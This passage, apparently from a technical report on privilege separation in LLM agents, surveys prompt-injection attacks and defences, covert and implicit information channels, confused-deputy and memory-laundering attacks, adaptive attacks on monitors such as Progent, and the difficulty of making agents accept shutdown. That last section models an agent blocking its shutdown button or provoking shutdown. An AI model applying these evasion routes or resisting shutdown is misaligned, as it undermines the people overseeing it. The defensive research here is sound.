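| Amount differs from the order | 3 | Clerk decides | Clerk decides |
| Supplier on file, but no order | 6 | Clerk decides | Clerk decides |
| Gives new bank details | 2 | Clerk decides | Staff phone the supplier |
| Supplier not on file | 1 | Clerk decides | Staff investigate |
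| Disputed | 1 | Clerk decides | Software refuses |
| **Requests to the clerk** | **40** | **40** | **9** |

The clerk receives 9 requests instead of 40, and the assistant handles 27 invoices (67.5%) without approval, compared with none before. If the clerk has 40 minutes for this work, the time for each request rises from one minute to almost four and a half. The £9,400 bill for a £940 job would be one of the three whose amounts differ, with the correct figure beside it.

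Most of the improvement comes from the orders. The supplier file alone would determine where the money goes for 39 of the invoices, but the amounts would still come from emails, and the clerk would still have to approve them.

Reducing approval requests is worthwhile only if the exceptions that make it possible rest on good evidence. The clerk could reduce the requests even further, from 40 to one, by endorsing the whole inbox each morning, but the system would then trust every forged invoice too.

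The 27 automatic payments are only as trustworthy as the orders. An employee who creates an order by copying the price from a supplier's email has endorsed that price, probably without realising it.

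## Checking for ways around the separation

If an employee copies a price from an email into an order, the price passes every later label check. Many ways around a separation work like this. Each check works correctly, but the information travels by a path, or under a label, that the designer overlooked.

Published attacks are an incomplete guide to these gaps. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) surveyed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About two-thirds covered attacks on what an agent reads, such as prompt injection, while fewer than 5% covered misused tools, injected code or sandbox escapes. A reviewer can find more gaps by looking for their causes, several of which computer scientists had described by 1988.

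| Way around | Cause | Sign that it is present | Defence | Cost of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered path | Layers share a file, memory, log or other resource that no rule mentions | One layer can write to it, and another layer or an outsider can read it | Remove the path, or label what passes through it | Faults are harder to trace; work slows down if timing is the path |
| Implicit flow | A decision depends on a secret | Something an outsider can observe changes when only the secret changes | Label decisions as well as data, or make the visible result the same every time | The software rejects some harmless actions |
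| Leaks that add up | Each run may reveal a little, and nobody counts the runs | An outsider can cause any number of attempts and see how each one ends | Limit attempts across runs | Honest users reach the limit too |
| Confused deputy | A component uses its own rights on a target that somebody else chose | A tool takes a name or number from one party and opens it with another's rights | Supply the right together with the target | The tools need new interfaces |
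| Wrong label at the source | Software trusts data by default, or labels a message by its sender alone | Data without a label counts as trusted | Treat unlabelled data as untrusted and secret | The software blocks more work until somebody labels every source |
| Memory without its label | A summary or the end of a session drops the label | Stored entries do not record their sources | Store the label with each entry | Old labels restrict new tasks |
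| Misleading text | The policy checks actions but not what people read | Untrusted text appears in the agent's answers without its source | Show the source, and check important facts elsewhere | The reader spends more time |

### Paths that no rule covers

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program. The confinement problem is how to stop that program from passing the customer's data to the program's owner or anyone else. Lampson pointed out that a leak usually leaves no trace, unlike a program's failure to do its job properly, which shows in its results.

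In the accounts assistant, the mail layer corresponds to the untrusted program, because whoever wrote the latest email may control it. The table lists Lampson's examples alongside paths that a carelessly built version of the assistant might contain.

| Lampson's example | Kind of channel | Possible counterpart in the accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The program remembers data until its owner calls it | Storage | A memory that the mail layer keeps from one email to the next |
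| It writes to a permanent file in its owner's directory | Storage | A folder that the company shares with suppliers |
| It creates a temporary file that its owner may read | Storage | A converted copy of an attachment |
| It sends a message to its owner's program | Storage | Direct messages between agents |
| It encodes data in the bill for its services | Legitimate | The reference on a payment |
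| It opens and closes a file, so that others find it locked or free | Storage | An invoice record that one layer locks while using it |
| It varies its use of the processor and disks | Covert | The time a supplier waits for an answer |

Storage channels are fairly easy to close once somebody has found them, but Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system. A reviewer can at least list everything each layer can read and write, including logs, error messages and temporary folders. Anything that one layer writes and another reads should appear in the design as a channel with its own rule.

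A developer might let the planning layer read the gateway's log so that it can explain failed payments. If the log includes the subject lines of incoming emails, text written by strangers reaches the planning model, which was never supposed to read any. Limiting the log to numeric codes would keep this text out, but staff would have less information for diagnosing faults.

Lampson's rules for confinement go further than this inventory. A confined program may keep nothing from one call to the next, and any untrusted program it calls must be confined too. In the mail layer, the second rule covers the converter that opens PDF attachments and any outside service that runs the model. Under a further rule, which Lampson called masking, the customer must determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. He compared this to a purchase order, where the customer works out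 the bill in advance and the vendor can turn down the job. The payment layer applies the same principle when it takes the amount from the company's order and ignores the figure in the email.

Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for effects not intended to carry information, such as a program's load on the machine. Masking them may mean slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, a 1975 paper by Steven Lipner concluded that closing covert channels seems to carry a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", while closing the other two kinds carries little penalty. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit how much the channel can carry. If the assistant sends payments and replies only at noon each day, their timing reveals much less about its internal state, but an urgent payment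 has to wait.

### Decisions that reveal a secret

Information can also flow without being copied. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, give the example of a program that sets y to 1 and then, if x is 0, sets y to 0. If x can only be 0 or 1, y ends up equal to x, although no step copies x into y. They call this an implicit flow. It occurs even when x is 1 and the second assignment doesn't run, because y staying at 1 reveals that x is not 0.

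Software that labels data only as a program runs can miss such a flow. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) shows this with a short program by J. S. Fenton. The program starts with a secret value a and two public variables, b and c, both set to false. A variable's label rises only when the program changes that variable.

| Step | If a is true | If a is false |
|---|---|---|
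| If a is false, set c to true | c stays false and public | c becomes true and secret |
| If c is false, set b to true | b becomes true and public | b stays false and public |

In both cases b ends up equal to a, but b's label is still public. CaMeL's interpreter has the same flaw. Denning's remedy is to have the compiler, which prepares code to run, add an instruction that raises c's label after the first step whether or not c has changed. LLMbda stops the program instead. Garby and colleagues explain that a step that depends on a secret may not add a message to a conversation still labelled public, because a run with a different secret would have left the conversation public and unchanged.

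Any such check has to be over-cautious. Denning and Denning showed that no procedure can decide for every program whether it ever leaks, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever finishes. Their method examines a program before it runs and rejects some programs that could never leak in practice.

The payment policy set out earlier for the accounts assistant also contains an implicit flow, because it lets a secret influence the decision to pay and the supplier can see when the money arrives. If the software postpones payments whenever the bank balance is below £20,000, a late payment suggests that the balance was low. The company could pay on fixed dates regardless of the balance and risk an overdraft, or it could declassify whether the balance is below that threshold and accept that suppliers may learn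 it.

Errors can also reveal secrets. In another example from Denning and Denning, a program repeatedly adds a secret number to a total and publishes the number of additions so far. It halts when the total exceeds the largest number the machine can hold, and dividing that number by the last published count gives an estimate of the secret. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels (unintended leaks) in their own system, one of which used an error that an attacker could trigger. An agent can give outsiders the same answer for every failure, but then a supplier with a genuine problem gets no useful explanation.

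### Small leaks that add up

Most flow-control systems accept that a stopped run can leak one bit, which is reasonable only if something limits the number of runs. Garby and colleagues object to CaMeL's untracked retry loop because an attacker who can keep triggering retries could eventually obtain a whole secret.

If an outsider can observe r runs and tell N outcomes apart in each, then

total leak ≤ r × log₂ N bits

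Suppose the assistant pays invoices automatically up to a secret limit and refers larger ones to a clerk, which takes a day longer. If the limit is a multiple of £50 and no more than £10,000, it has 200 possible values, or about 7.6 bits of information. The supplier can tell from the payment time whether an invoice was over the limit, so as few as eight invoices could reveal it. A supplier who knows the limit can overcharge without a clerk seeing the bill.

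Tracking labels through the agent's own retry loop removes one source of repetition. Repetition may also come from outside the agent, for example from a scheduler that restarts failed jobs or a supplier who sends another invoice. So the software has to keep its count for each supplier between runs and pass the work to a clerk once a supplier reaches the limit. Honest suppliers who send many invoices will also reach the limit.

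The total also matters when a FIDES policy accepts yes-or-no answers that it would reject as free text. The developers of FIDES left this option off in their tests. Garby and colleagues point out that a reviewer looking at one run cannot tell whether such an answer is the intended exception or a leak.

Records of blocked actions also need protection. Denning warned that a program could deliberately break the rules a certain number of times so that its owner could read a secret number from the record of aborted operations. Leaving violations out of the record, or recording them only above some threshold, prevents this but makes faults harder to find. An agent's operator usually needs the full record, so it is better to restrict who may read it. A change of label can also reveal information. If a shared file becomes secret, people who could open it before can no longer see it, and they may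 be able to guess why.

### The confused deputy

A component can stay within its permissions and still use them for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler on a commercial computer service. The operators had let the compiler write to any file in its own directory so that it could record statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it, and the billing information was lost.

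Hardy traced the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had its own permission to write statistics and the user's permission to write output, but no way to indicate which one it was using. Checking the file name would not have solved the problem, because users sometimes had good reason to name a file in another directory, and the set of sensitive files could change. The company then added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

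An agent can become a confused deputy whenever it applies its operator's credentials to a target that someone else has chosen. Suppose the accounts assistant sends suppliers documents they request by reference number, and Marsh Printing emails the number of a competitor's price list. The email contains no injected instruction, sending documents is part of the assistant's job, and the gateway can open every file in the archive, so the assistant sends the price list. A secrecy label on the list would have prevented this, but checking only whether the assistant may send documents would not.

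Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies an object and grants the right to use it. His compiler would have held one capability for the statistics file and received another from the user for the output. A user with no right to the billing file could not have supplied a capability for it. In CaMeL, the word instead means a tag that records a value's sources and permitted readers.

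When the accounts assistant handles an email from Marsh, the software could supply tokens only for Marsh's own documents. A competitor's reference number would then not open any document. The tokens must also go to the right layer, because a model that holds tokens for both suppliers' documents might still pick the wrong one after reading a persuasive email.

Hardy reports that systems built on capabilities were usually smaller than comparable ones and performed very well, though he worked for the company that made them. He also warns that adding capabilities to an existing system sometimes combined the disadvantages of both approaches. The designer of an agent can seldom start afresh, since banks and mail providers already have their own login systems. The gateway would have to translate between tokens and ordinary credentials, which adds code that somebody must check.

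### Labels that are wrong from the start

Software can track labels perfectly and still reach the wrong decision if the first label is wrong. Narisetty and colleagues found that every system they surveyed under-specifies how to assign that first label, and they expect real deployments to fail at this step. For example, if a colleague forwards a supplier's message with the comment "see below", the sender is trusted but most of the text is not. A single label will be wrong for part of the message, so the software needs to label each passage or give the whole message the label of its least trusted author.

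A missing label can do more harm than an overly strict one. According to Narisetty and colleagues, FIDES treats data as trusted if its label was forgotten. LLMbda similarly treats unlabelled values as trustworthy and public by default. This saves developers from labelling everything, but gives them no warning if they forget a source. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults suggests treating unlabelled data as untrusted and secret instead. Developers would then soon notice a forgotten source, because payments would be blocked.

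Designers can also overlook the descriptions that tell a model what its tools do. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) examined two earlier defences, f-Secure and IsolateGPT, which trusted these descriptions without checking them. An app's developer writes its description, so a malicious developer could influence the plan before the agent had read any outside data. Li, Mallick and colleagues demonstrated this against IsolateGPT.

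Their own system, Abstract-Concrete-Execute, is unrelated to the six-layer ACE. It first writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone, with steps such as "read a file" and "send an email". It then matches each step to an installed app and checks the complete plan against flow rules before running it. Li, Mallick and colleagues report that it blocked every attack in two standard benchmarks and completed more than 80% of the tasks in a test of tool use. A false app description could presumably still get that app chosen for a step, but it could not add steps to the abstract plan. Like the dual-model pattern, this design does not suit tasks where each step depends on the result of the previous one.

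### Memory that outlasts its label

Many agents use a model to summarize one task in short notes for later ones. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how this can remove the boundary that marked outside information as untrusted. Suppose the accounts assistant reads a stranger's email saying that Marsh Printing has changed banks, and a model records "Marsh Printing changed banks in May". A month later, the note looks like something the company knows.

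Labels that last for only one run cannot prevent this. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels when a planner's run ends. Denning had found a related gap in ADEPT, an early system that tracked the classification of files. A process's label could only rise while it ran, but the next process started with its own label, so a secret could pass from the first to the second through a shared variable whose label had never changed.

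MemLineage attaches the label to the stored entry, so notes derived from outside text keep it in every later session. It can run underneath FIDES, which would then check those labels while planning. The defence in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* records each entry's source, trust level and history of changes. The platform, not the model, maintains this record. The defence's principle is that a memory should not gain authority its source lacked. The agent may use the note about Marsh's bank to answer a question, but not to justify a payment to the new account.

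*AgentKernel* (2026) labels each memory entry separately, so one bad entry does not taint the whole memory, and keeps entries private to each agent unless somebody explicitly shares them. It also marks retrieved memories as data that the agent cannot interpret as instructions. If that mark is only text in the model's context, it has the same weakness as the roles in Codex.

Persistent labels extend label creep to later sessions, because any task that uses a note inherits the labels of everything the note draws on. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) calls for research into labelling rules that still work after a model paraphrases text and don't restrict the agent too much.

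It also recommends that agents' memories have version histories, expiry dates and a way to restore an earlier state. Formats that reveal tampering can show that an entry has changed, but not whether its content is harmful. A harmful entry is harder to remove once an agent has passed it on to others, so the history should also record which agents received each entry and which later notes used it.

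### Text that misleads the reader

A hostile document can do harm even if the agent takes no improper action. Narisetty and colleagues give two examples: a poisoned document that leads to a misleading summary, and an injected instruction addressed to the user. They note that CaMeL's stated goals explicitly exclude such harms, and that the problem grows as people act on more of the text that agents produce.

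Suppose a manager asks the assistant to summarise a contract before renewing it, and hidden text in the contract leads the model to leave out the penalty clause. The agent has only read a file and answered its user, so a monitor that checks tool calls finds nothing to block. Labels help only a little, because any summary of the contract would be labelled untrusted, even an accurate one.

The assistant can place each statement in a summary beside its source passage, which makes false statements easier to catch. This does not reveal omissions, so the manager still has to read the clauses that matter in the original. Doing that for every document would remove most of the benefit of a summary, so it makes sense to do it only for decisions that are hard to reverse.

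## Measuring security, usefulness and cost

Automated tests also tend to miss misleading summaries, because most score an agent's actions. The best-known test, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), is the source of many of the attack success rates published for separated agents.

### What happens in an AgentDojo run

AgentDojo simulates four settings, each with requests a user might make and goals an attacker might have. Pairing every request with every goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases.

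| Setting | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack messaging | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| **Total** | **97** | **27** | **629** |

In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker wants money sent to another account. The software writes the attacker's text into the simulated file, gives the agent the user's request and lets it call tools until it finishes. Two short programs then check the result. One determines whether the agent completed the user's task by reading its answer and comparing the simulated data before and after the run. The other checks whether the attacker succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as a judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge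 too.

The checks produce three rates:

- Benign utility is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of the 629 cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The attack success rate is the share of the 629 cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without a task completion rate. A low attack success rate may also mean that the agent is too weak to do what the attacker wants. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes a way to check for this with AgentDojo, which can give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request to test whether the agent can complete it.

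AgentDojo's tasks are simpler than much real work. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, and that the average task takes about 3.5 steps. Outside text in AgentDojo also rarely contains instructions the agent should follow, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. A defence that fixes the plan at the start and ignores all outside instructions therefore loses little on this benchmark.

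Each AgentDojo run also starts with an empty context, so the benchmark does not test injections that take effect in a later task. It also does not focus on false data, so Kim and colleagues had to add such attacks when they tested PFI. The benchmark may be too harsh in one respect. Li, Wen and colleagues object that it puts injections into the main text of a harmless person's own website, although a real attacker could more plausibly buy an advertisement.

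### Approvals, model calls and delay

Attack success and task completion don't measure the work and time a defence requires, so a reviewer also needs the number of approvals per completed task, the number of model calls and tokens, and the delay. Prudentia measures the need for approvals by reporting the share of tasks completed without any.

Wang and colleagues measured the time and tokens that eight defences used on AgentPI, their own benchmark of tasks in which the agent has to act on what it finds. Some defences that restrict actions used up to three times the resources of the undefended agent. Others made the agent refuse so early that it became useless for complex tasks. None of the eight combined strong protection with high usefulness and low delay.

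### Why fixed attacks overstate security

Most published tests on AgentDojo use one standard attack wording, which tells the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any given attack. In their tests, the standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 45.8% of cases when it addressed the model and the user in general terms, but in only 23.7% when it called the model by the wrong name. A defence might achieve a similar drop just by disrupting the wording.

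Fixed attacks also become less useful for testing as they age. Li, Wen and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models on the most popular attack texts. If so, a low attack success rate on a new model may show only that the model was trained on those texts, and an attacker can write different ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences, mostly filters, special prompts and extra training. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences.

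Attacking a policy outside the model is different because the attacker has to get a harmful action past a check that does not read the text. Narisetty and colleagues argued that nobody had yet tested such policies thoroughly against adaptive attackers, and in June 2026 they reported a test of one, Progent.

### Progent under an adapted attack

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that checks each tool call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, for example allowing Slack messages only to the user. The monitor blocks any call that no rule allows.

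A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes after each tool result. A solver, which is an ordinary program, compares the old and new rules. If the new rules allow nothing that the old ones forbade, they take effect automatically. Otherwise they need approval. The operator can have a person decide, or set the system to always approve or always refuse. Hostile text may fool the model that writes the rules, but it can't add a permission without this approval.

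In the designers' own tests, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and 6% of the rule changes needed approval. With one change considered after each tool call and 3.5 calls per task, approval would be needed about once every five tasks.

Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model run on their own hardware. The same model acted as the agent and wrote Progent's rules, which it could widen as well as narrow. They paired the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings with every attacker's goal, and ran the whole experiment three times. Their adapted attack presented the harmful action as a routine, already approved step, in the hope that the rule-writing model would allow it.

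The table gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of tasks completed under attack.

| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% / 31.9% | 1.9% / 31.9% | 3.7% / 31.0% |
| Slack | 58.3% / 47.5% | 10.8% / 20.8% | 4.2% / 19.2% |
| Office work | 0% / 56.3% | 0% / 28.5% | 0% / 27.1% |
| **Mean** | **25.8% / 45.2%** | **4.2% / 27.1%** | **2.6% / 25.8%** |

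Progent cut successful attacks to about a sixth, and the adapted attack did no better than the standard one. But the counts are small, with 17 successful attacks in 480 runs in the middle column and 13 in 480 in the last. The adapted attack may also have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its gentler wording, meant for the rule-writing model, made the agent less likely to obey.

The zeros for office work can't be used to judge Progent, because the undefended agent also resisted every attack there. In a run that Narisetty and colleagues examined, the agent read the injection, ignored it and answered the user's question. Excluding office work raises the three mean attack success rates to about 39%, 6% and 4%.

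With Progent, the agent also completed fewer tasks (27.1% instead of 45.2%) and needed about 15 times as many model calls. For an accounts assistant that normally makes four calls per invoice, forty invoices would take 8 minutes without Progent and two hours with it, if every call took three seconds and the calls ran one after another. A company could accept two hours for an overnight job, but not while a clerk waits.

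Narisetty and colleagues list further limits. They tested one defence on a weak agent, with a small selection of tasks and one type of adapted attack. They did not try an attack that uses only tools the policy already allows, or one optimised automatically using the model's internals. Shi and colleagues had used GPT-4o to write Progent's rules, and a stronger model could make them safer or introduce other weaknesses. The travel tasks are missing because the small model got stuck in very long loops. The three repeats used the same tasks, so their almost identical results show only that the experiment is repeatable.

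The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its authors have a commercial interest in the outcome because they work for LaunchSafe, which builds its own agent-security tools on the same type of defence. They acknowledge that one result of this size does not show that Progent would withstand a serious attacker.

### Harder tasks and stronger attacks

AgentDyn, a benchmark by Li, Wen and colleagues, had already shown a different weakness in February 2026. It has 60 tasks in online shopping, software projects and daily life, which combine with 28 attacker goals to give 560 security cases. Every task requires the agent to revise its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from outside. The average task takes 7.1 steps, about twice as many as in AgentDojo.

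Progent still stopped most attacks, but it also kept agents from completing most of the tasks they could otherwise complete. With GPT-4o, it reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7% and task completion from 53.3% to 6.7%. Even with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four main models, task completion fell from 51.7% to 25.0%. Li, Wen and colleagues found that Progent often chose the wrong permissions when there were many tools, and that these errors built up until it blocked almost every useful tool. CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models, so its attack success rate of zero is meaningless.

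AgentDyn used the standard fixed attack, which the paper acknowledges is weak against recent models. It also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so the results don't reflect tasks that could have succeeded if a user had granted more rights.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) added an adaptive attacker, a separate language model that rewrites each injection up to six times. After each attempt, the model receives only the injection's success rate. The researchers tested ten defences on 389 AgentDojo cases. They omitted the office tasks because the agents had completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in about half of those cases.

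| Model | Attack success without a defence, fixed / adapted | Attack success with Progent, fixed / adapted | Tasks completed without an attack, no defence / Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% / 52.4% | 8.2% / 7.7% | 66.7% / 63.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% / 8.7% | 1.8% / 1.5% | 77.2% / 73.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% / 34.7% | 1.5% / 3.6% | 63.2% / 57.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.6% / 16.5% | 2.8% / 4.6% | 89.5% / 78.9% |
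| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% / 1.8% | 0% / 0.5% | 70.2% / 63.2% |

Progent resisted attacks fairly well on all five models. By contrast, PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. These tests used better models and a more capable attacker than LaunchSafe did, and the results agree.

The averages hide a weakness that appeared when Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much of the instruction the user left to outside text. In 24 of the 389 cases, the user named no action and asked the agent to do whatever a document said. On DeepSeek V4 Flash protected by Progent, the fixed attack succeeded in one of these cases and the adapted attack in five. Five successes are too few for a reliable rate, but a company whose staff often delegate this way should test such requests separately.

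The adapted figures are probably lower than a determined attacker would achieve. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the injections against a version of Progent whose rules came from a different model. They also did not count attacks that only reused an existing text, which explains why some adapted rates are lower than the fixed ones. A real attacker would use whichever injection worked better, fixed or adapted. Neither research group designed Progent, but members of both had designed a competing defence, DRIFT, and some of Ma's group had also designed another, ROPE.

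### No successes in 629 trials

Suppose a defence stops all 629 attacks and the trials are independent. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)⁶²⁹, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.48%. The true success rate could therefore still be as high as about 0.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

| True success rate | Chance of no successes in 629 trials | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries |
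|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 93.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 53.3% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.3% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 0.2% | More than 99.99% |

If each attack email has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sends 1,000 will almost certainly succeed at least once. A tester would need about 30,000 independent trials without a successful attack to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.01%.

AgentDojo's cases are not independent, though, because they reuse 27 goals and usually the same wording. At the extreme, if only the goal affected the outcome, the benchmark would amount to 27 trials, and a result with no successful attacks would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to 10.5%. Rerunning the same cases does not solve this because it adds no new goals.

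An average attack success rate of 1% could mean that attacks succeed once in a hundred tries on every case, or that they succeed every time on one case in a hundred. In the second situation, an attacker who finds the vulnerable case can succeed whenever they like, while 1,000 attempts on the others achieve nothing. A random sample of attacks also doesn't represent real attackers, who learn from failures and choose the easiest target.

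Narisetty and colleagues cite results from an adaptive attack test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments. The attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%, so some cases evidently resisted repeated attack. Even so, the single-attempt rate was a very poor measure of the danger. A useful test therefore reports the share of cases that an attacker can break within a stated number of tries, when the attacker knows the defence and learns from each result.

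Repeating a test matters less when a fixed rule removes the attacker's influence, such as a rule that account numbers come only from the supplier file. In that case, a tester should focus on finding software errors and people who can alter the file.

### Published results side by side

The table gives results without and with each defence. Unless it states otherwise, the attacks were fixed and the completion rates come from runs without an attack.

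| Defence and source | Test | Attack success rate | Tasks completed | Main difficulty in comparing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFI, Kim and colleagues | AgentDojo with added false data, four models | 39–81% / 0% | 81.4% / 61.9% | An alert to the user counts as a stopped attack |
| Two-agent OpenClaw, Cheng and Tsao | 649 emails, GPT-5-mini | 100% / 0% | Not measured | Every email had already worked on the undefended agent |
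| Type-directed separation, Jacob and colleagues | Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 98.9% / 0% | 68.3% / 45.0% | The message format suits one kind of task |
| FIDES, Costa and colleagues | AgentDojo | 152 successes / none | About 84% / 50%, GPT-4o | The labels were based on the benchmark's own attacks |
| Randori, Garby and colleagues | AgentDojo banking, three models | Not given / 2 of 1,296 runs | Not given / 65–75% | Only 16 user tasks |
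| Progent, Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo | 39.9% / 1.0% | Largely unchanged | The designers tested their own system |
| Progent, Narisetty and colleagues | 24 AgentDojo tasks, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% / 4.2%; 2.6% adapted | 45.2% / 27.1%, under attack | Weak agent and a single adapted attack |
| Progent, Li, Wen and colleagues | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% / 1.7% | 53.3% / 6.7% | Longer tasks, with no confirmation from users |
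| Progent, Ma and colleagues | 389 AgentDojo cases, five models, adapted attack | 1.8–52.4% / 0.5–7.7% | 63–90% / 58–79% | No office tasks |
| CaMeL, Ma and colleagues | The same 389 cases, models and attacker | 1.8–52.4% / 0–1.8% | 63–90% / 26–53% | No office tasks |

Two AgentDojo results may come from different sets of test cases. Debenedetti and colleagues published 629 cases, but Hofer and colleagues describe more than 900, and several of the studies above used only a selection. The choice of model matters just as much. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL completed 26.3% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 52.6% with GPT-5.4-mini. A defence also has little to prevent if attacks rarely succeed against the undefended model, as with Claude Haiku 4.5.

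Defences also differ in how much preparation they need. CaMeL needs security policies written for each set of tools. Its developers supplied these for AgentDojo, but Ma and colleagues did not run it on AgentDyn because it would have needed many new ones. A company that buys a defence because of its AgentDojo score may have to do this preparation itself.

The last two rows of the table come closest to a fair comparison, because the cases, models and type of attacker were the same. CaMeL let fewer adapted attacks through than Progent on three of the five models, tied on one and did slightly worse on one, but it completed fewer tasks on all five.

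## Judging whether separation makes an agent easier to correct

Published tests of separated agents mostly count successful attacks and completed tasks, and don't measure whether the people responsible for an agent can stop it or change how it works. Soares and colleagues thought that failing to make a highly autonomous system corrigible would be reason enough to abandon the project. Their four requirements for such a system include obeying a stop command, being honest with its programmers, and ensuring that people can correct its subsystems too.

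These requirements mostly concern what a system is inclined to do, whereas privilege separation changes what it can do. The case for separation therefore depends on how far people can impose corrections on a system that is unwilling to accept them.

### Why a stop button is hard to build into an agent's goals

Soares and colleagues studied shutdown as a simple case of correction. Their hypothetical agent maximises a score. It acts once, the programmers decide whether to press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again.

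Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 points and there is a 20% chance that the programmers press the button. The agent can interfere with the button, which lowers its score by one point, but only if the agent keeps running. The table gives the agent's expected score.

| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone (20% chance of shutdown) | Block the button (0%) | Provoke the programmers (90%) |
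|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | **9** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 12 | 9 | **18.9** |

The agent leaves the shutdown button alone only when the reward for shutting down is about equal to the reward for finishing the task. If the shutdown reward is too low, the agent does best by blocking the button, and if it is too high, by getting someone to press it, perhaps by causing harm on purpose.

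This balance is hard to maintain because the value of the task changes as the agent works. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a method called utility indifference, which adds a correction to the shutdown score for each first action a:

f(a) = E[task score | no shutdown; a] − E[shutdown score | shutdown; a]

E stands for the expected value. With this correction, the agent expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed, so it shuts down on command and has no incentive to make shutdown more or less likely. But it also has no incentive to ensure that its subsystems shut down when the button is pressed. If it writes a helper program, it won't make that program stoppable if doing so takes even slightly more effort.

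Another flaw in the method is that the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. In one example, a coin toss earns 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, an average of 5. The agent can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Because the agent assumes the button will stay unpressed, which now happens only after heads, it expects 10 points even though the odds of heads haven't changed.

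Soares and colleagues found no scoring rule that met all their requirements. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that no single reward score can make an agent that maximises it meet all five corrigibility criteria across a certain class of problems. In these problems, the agent can, among other things, shut down for no further reward or permanently rewire its reward to a higher value. The result leaves open designs that don't rely on a single score.

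*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets a narrower goal that leaves out deception and the repair of safety measures. It also drops an earlier rule that agents should never cause their own shutdown, since an agent might be right to encourage its shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

These results show that writing "accept shutdown" into an agent's goals is harder than it looks, which is a good reason to see whether the agent's structure can help. They don't show that every agent will resist correction, since a language model may not behave like a score maximiser.

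### The argument from layers

Shapiro and colleagues claim that privilege separation aids corrigibility because ACE's top layer, the Aspirational Layer, can monitor the others and correct deviations. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. Lower layers cannot alter higher ones.
2. A higher layer sees the messages of the layers below it.
3. It can therefore notice when they go wrong and intervene.

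Ordinary software can make the claim about altering literally true, as it does for the gate, rules and log in Jing's design. Testing showed why this matters when Jing removed the sandbox for comparison and two test commands accidentally reached the live system through a network path and deleted a protected file. An automatic check detected the deletion, and Jing restored the file.

But a lower layer can influence a higher one without altering it, as with the false report about the boiler in ACE. Write protection keeps the top layer's constitution intact but doesn't protect the judgements the layer makes with it. Hossain and colleagues attribute much of agents' insecurity to weak isolation between their parts. They warn that an injection can change an agent's goals, and that the effects may go unnoticed until the agent has taken many more steps.

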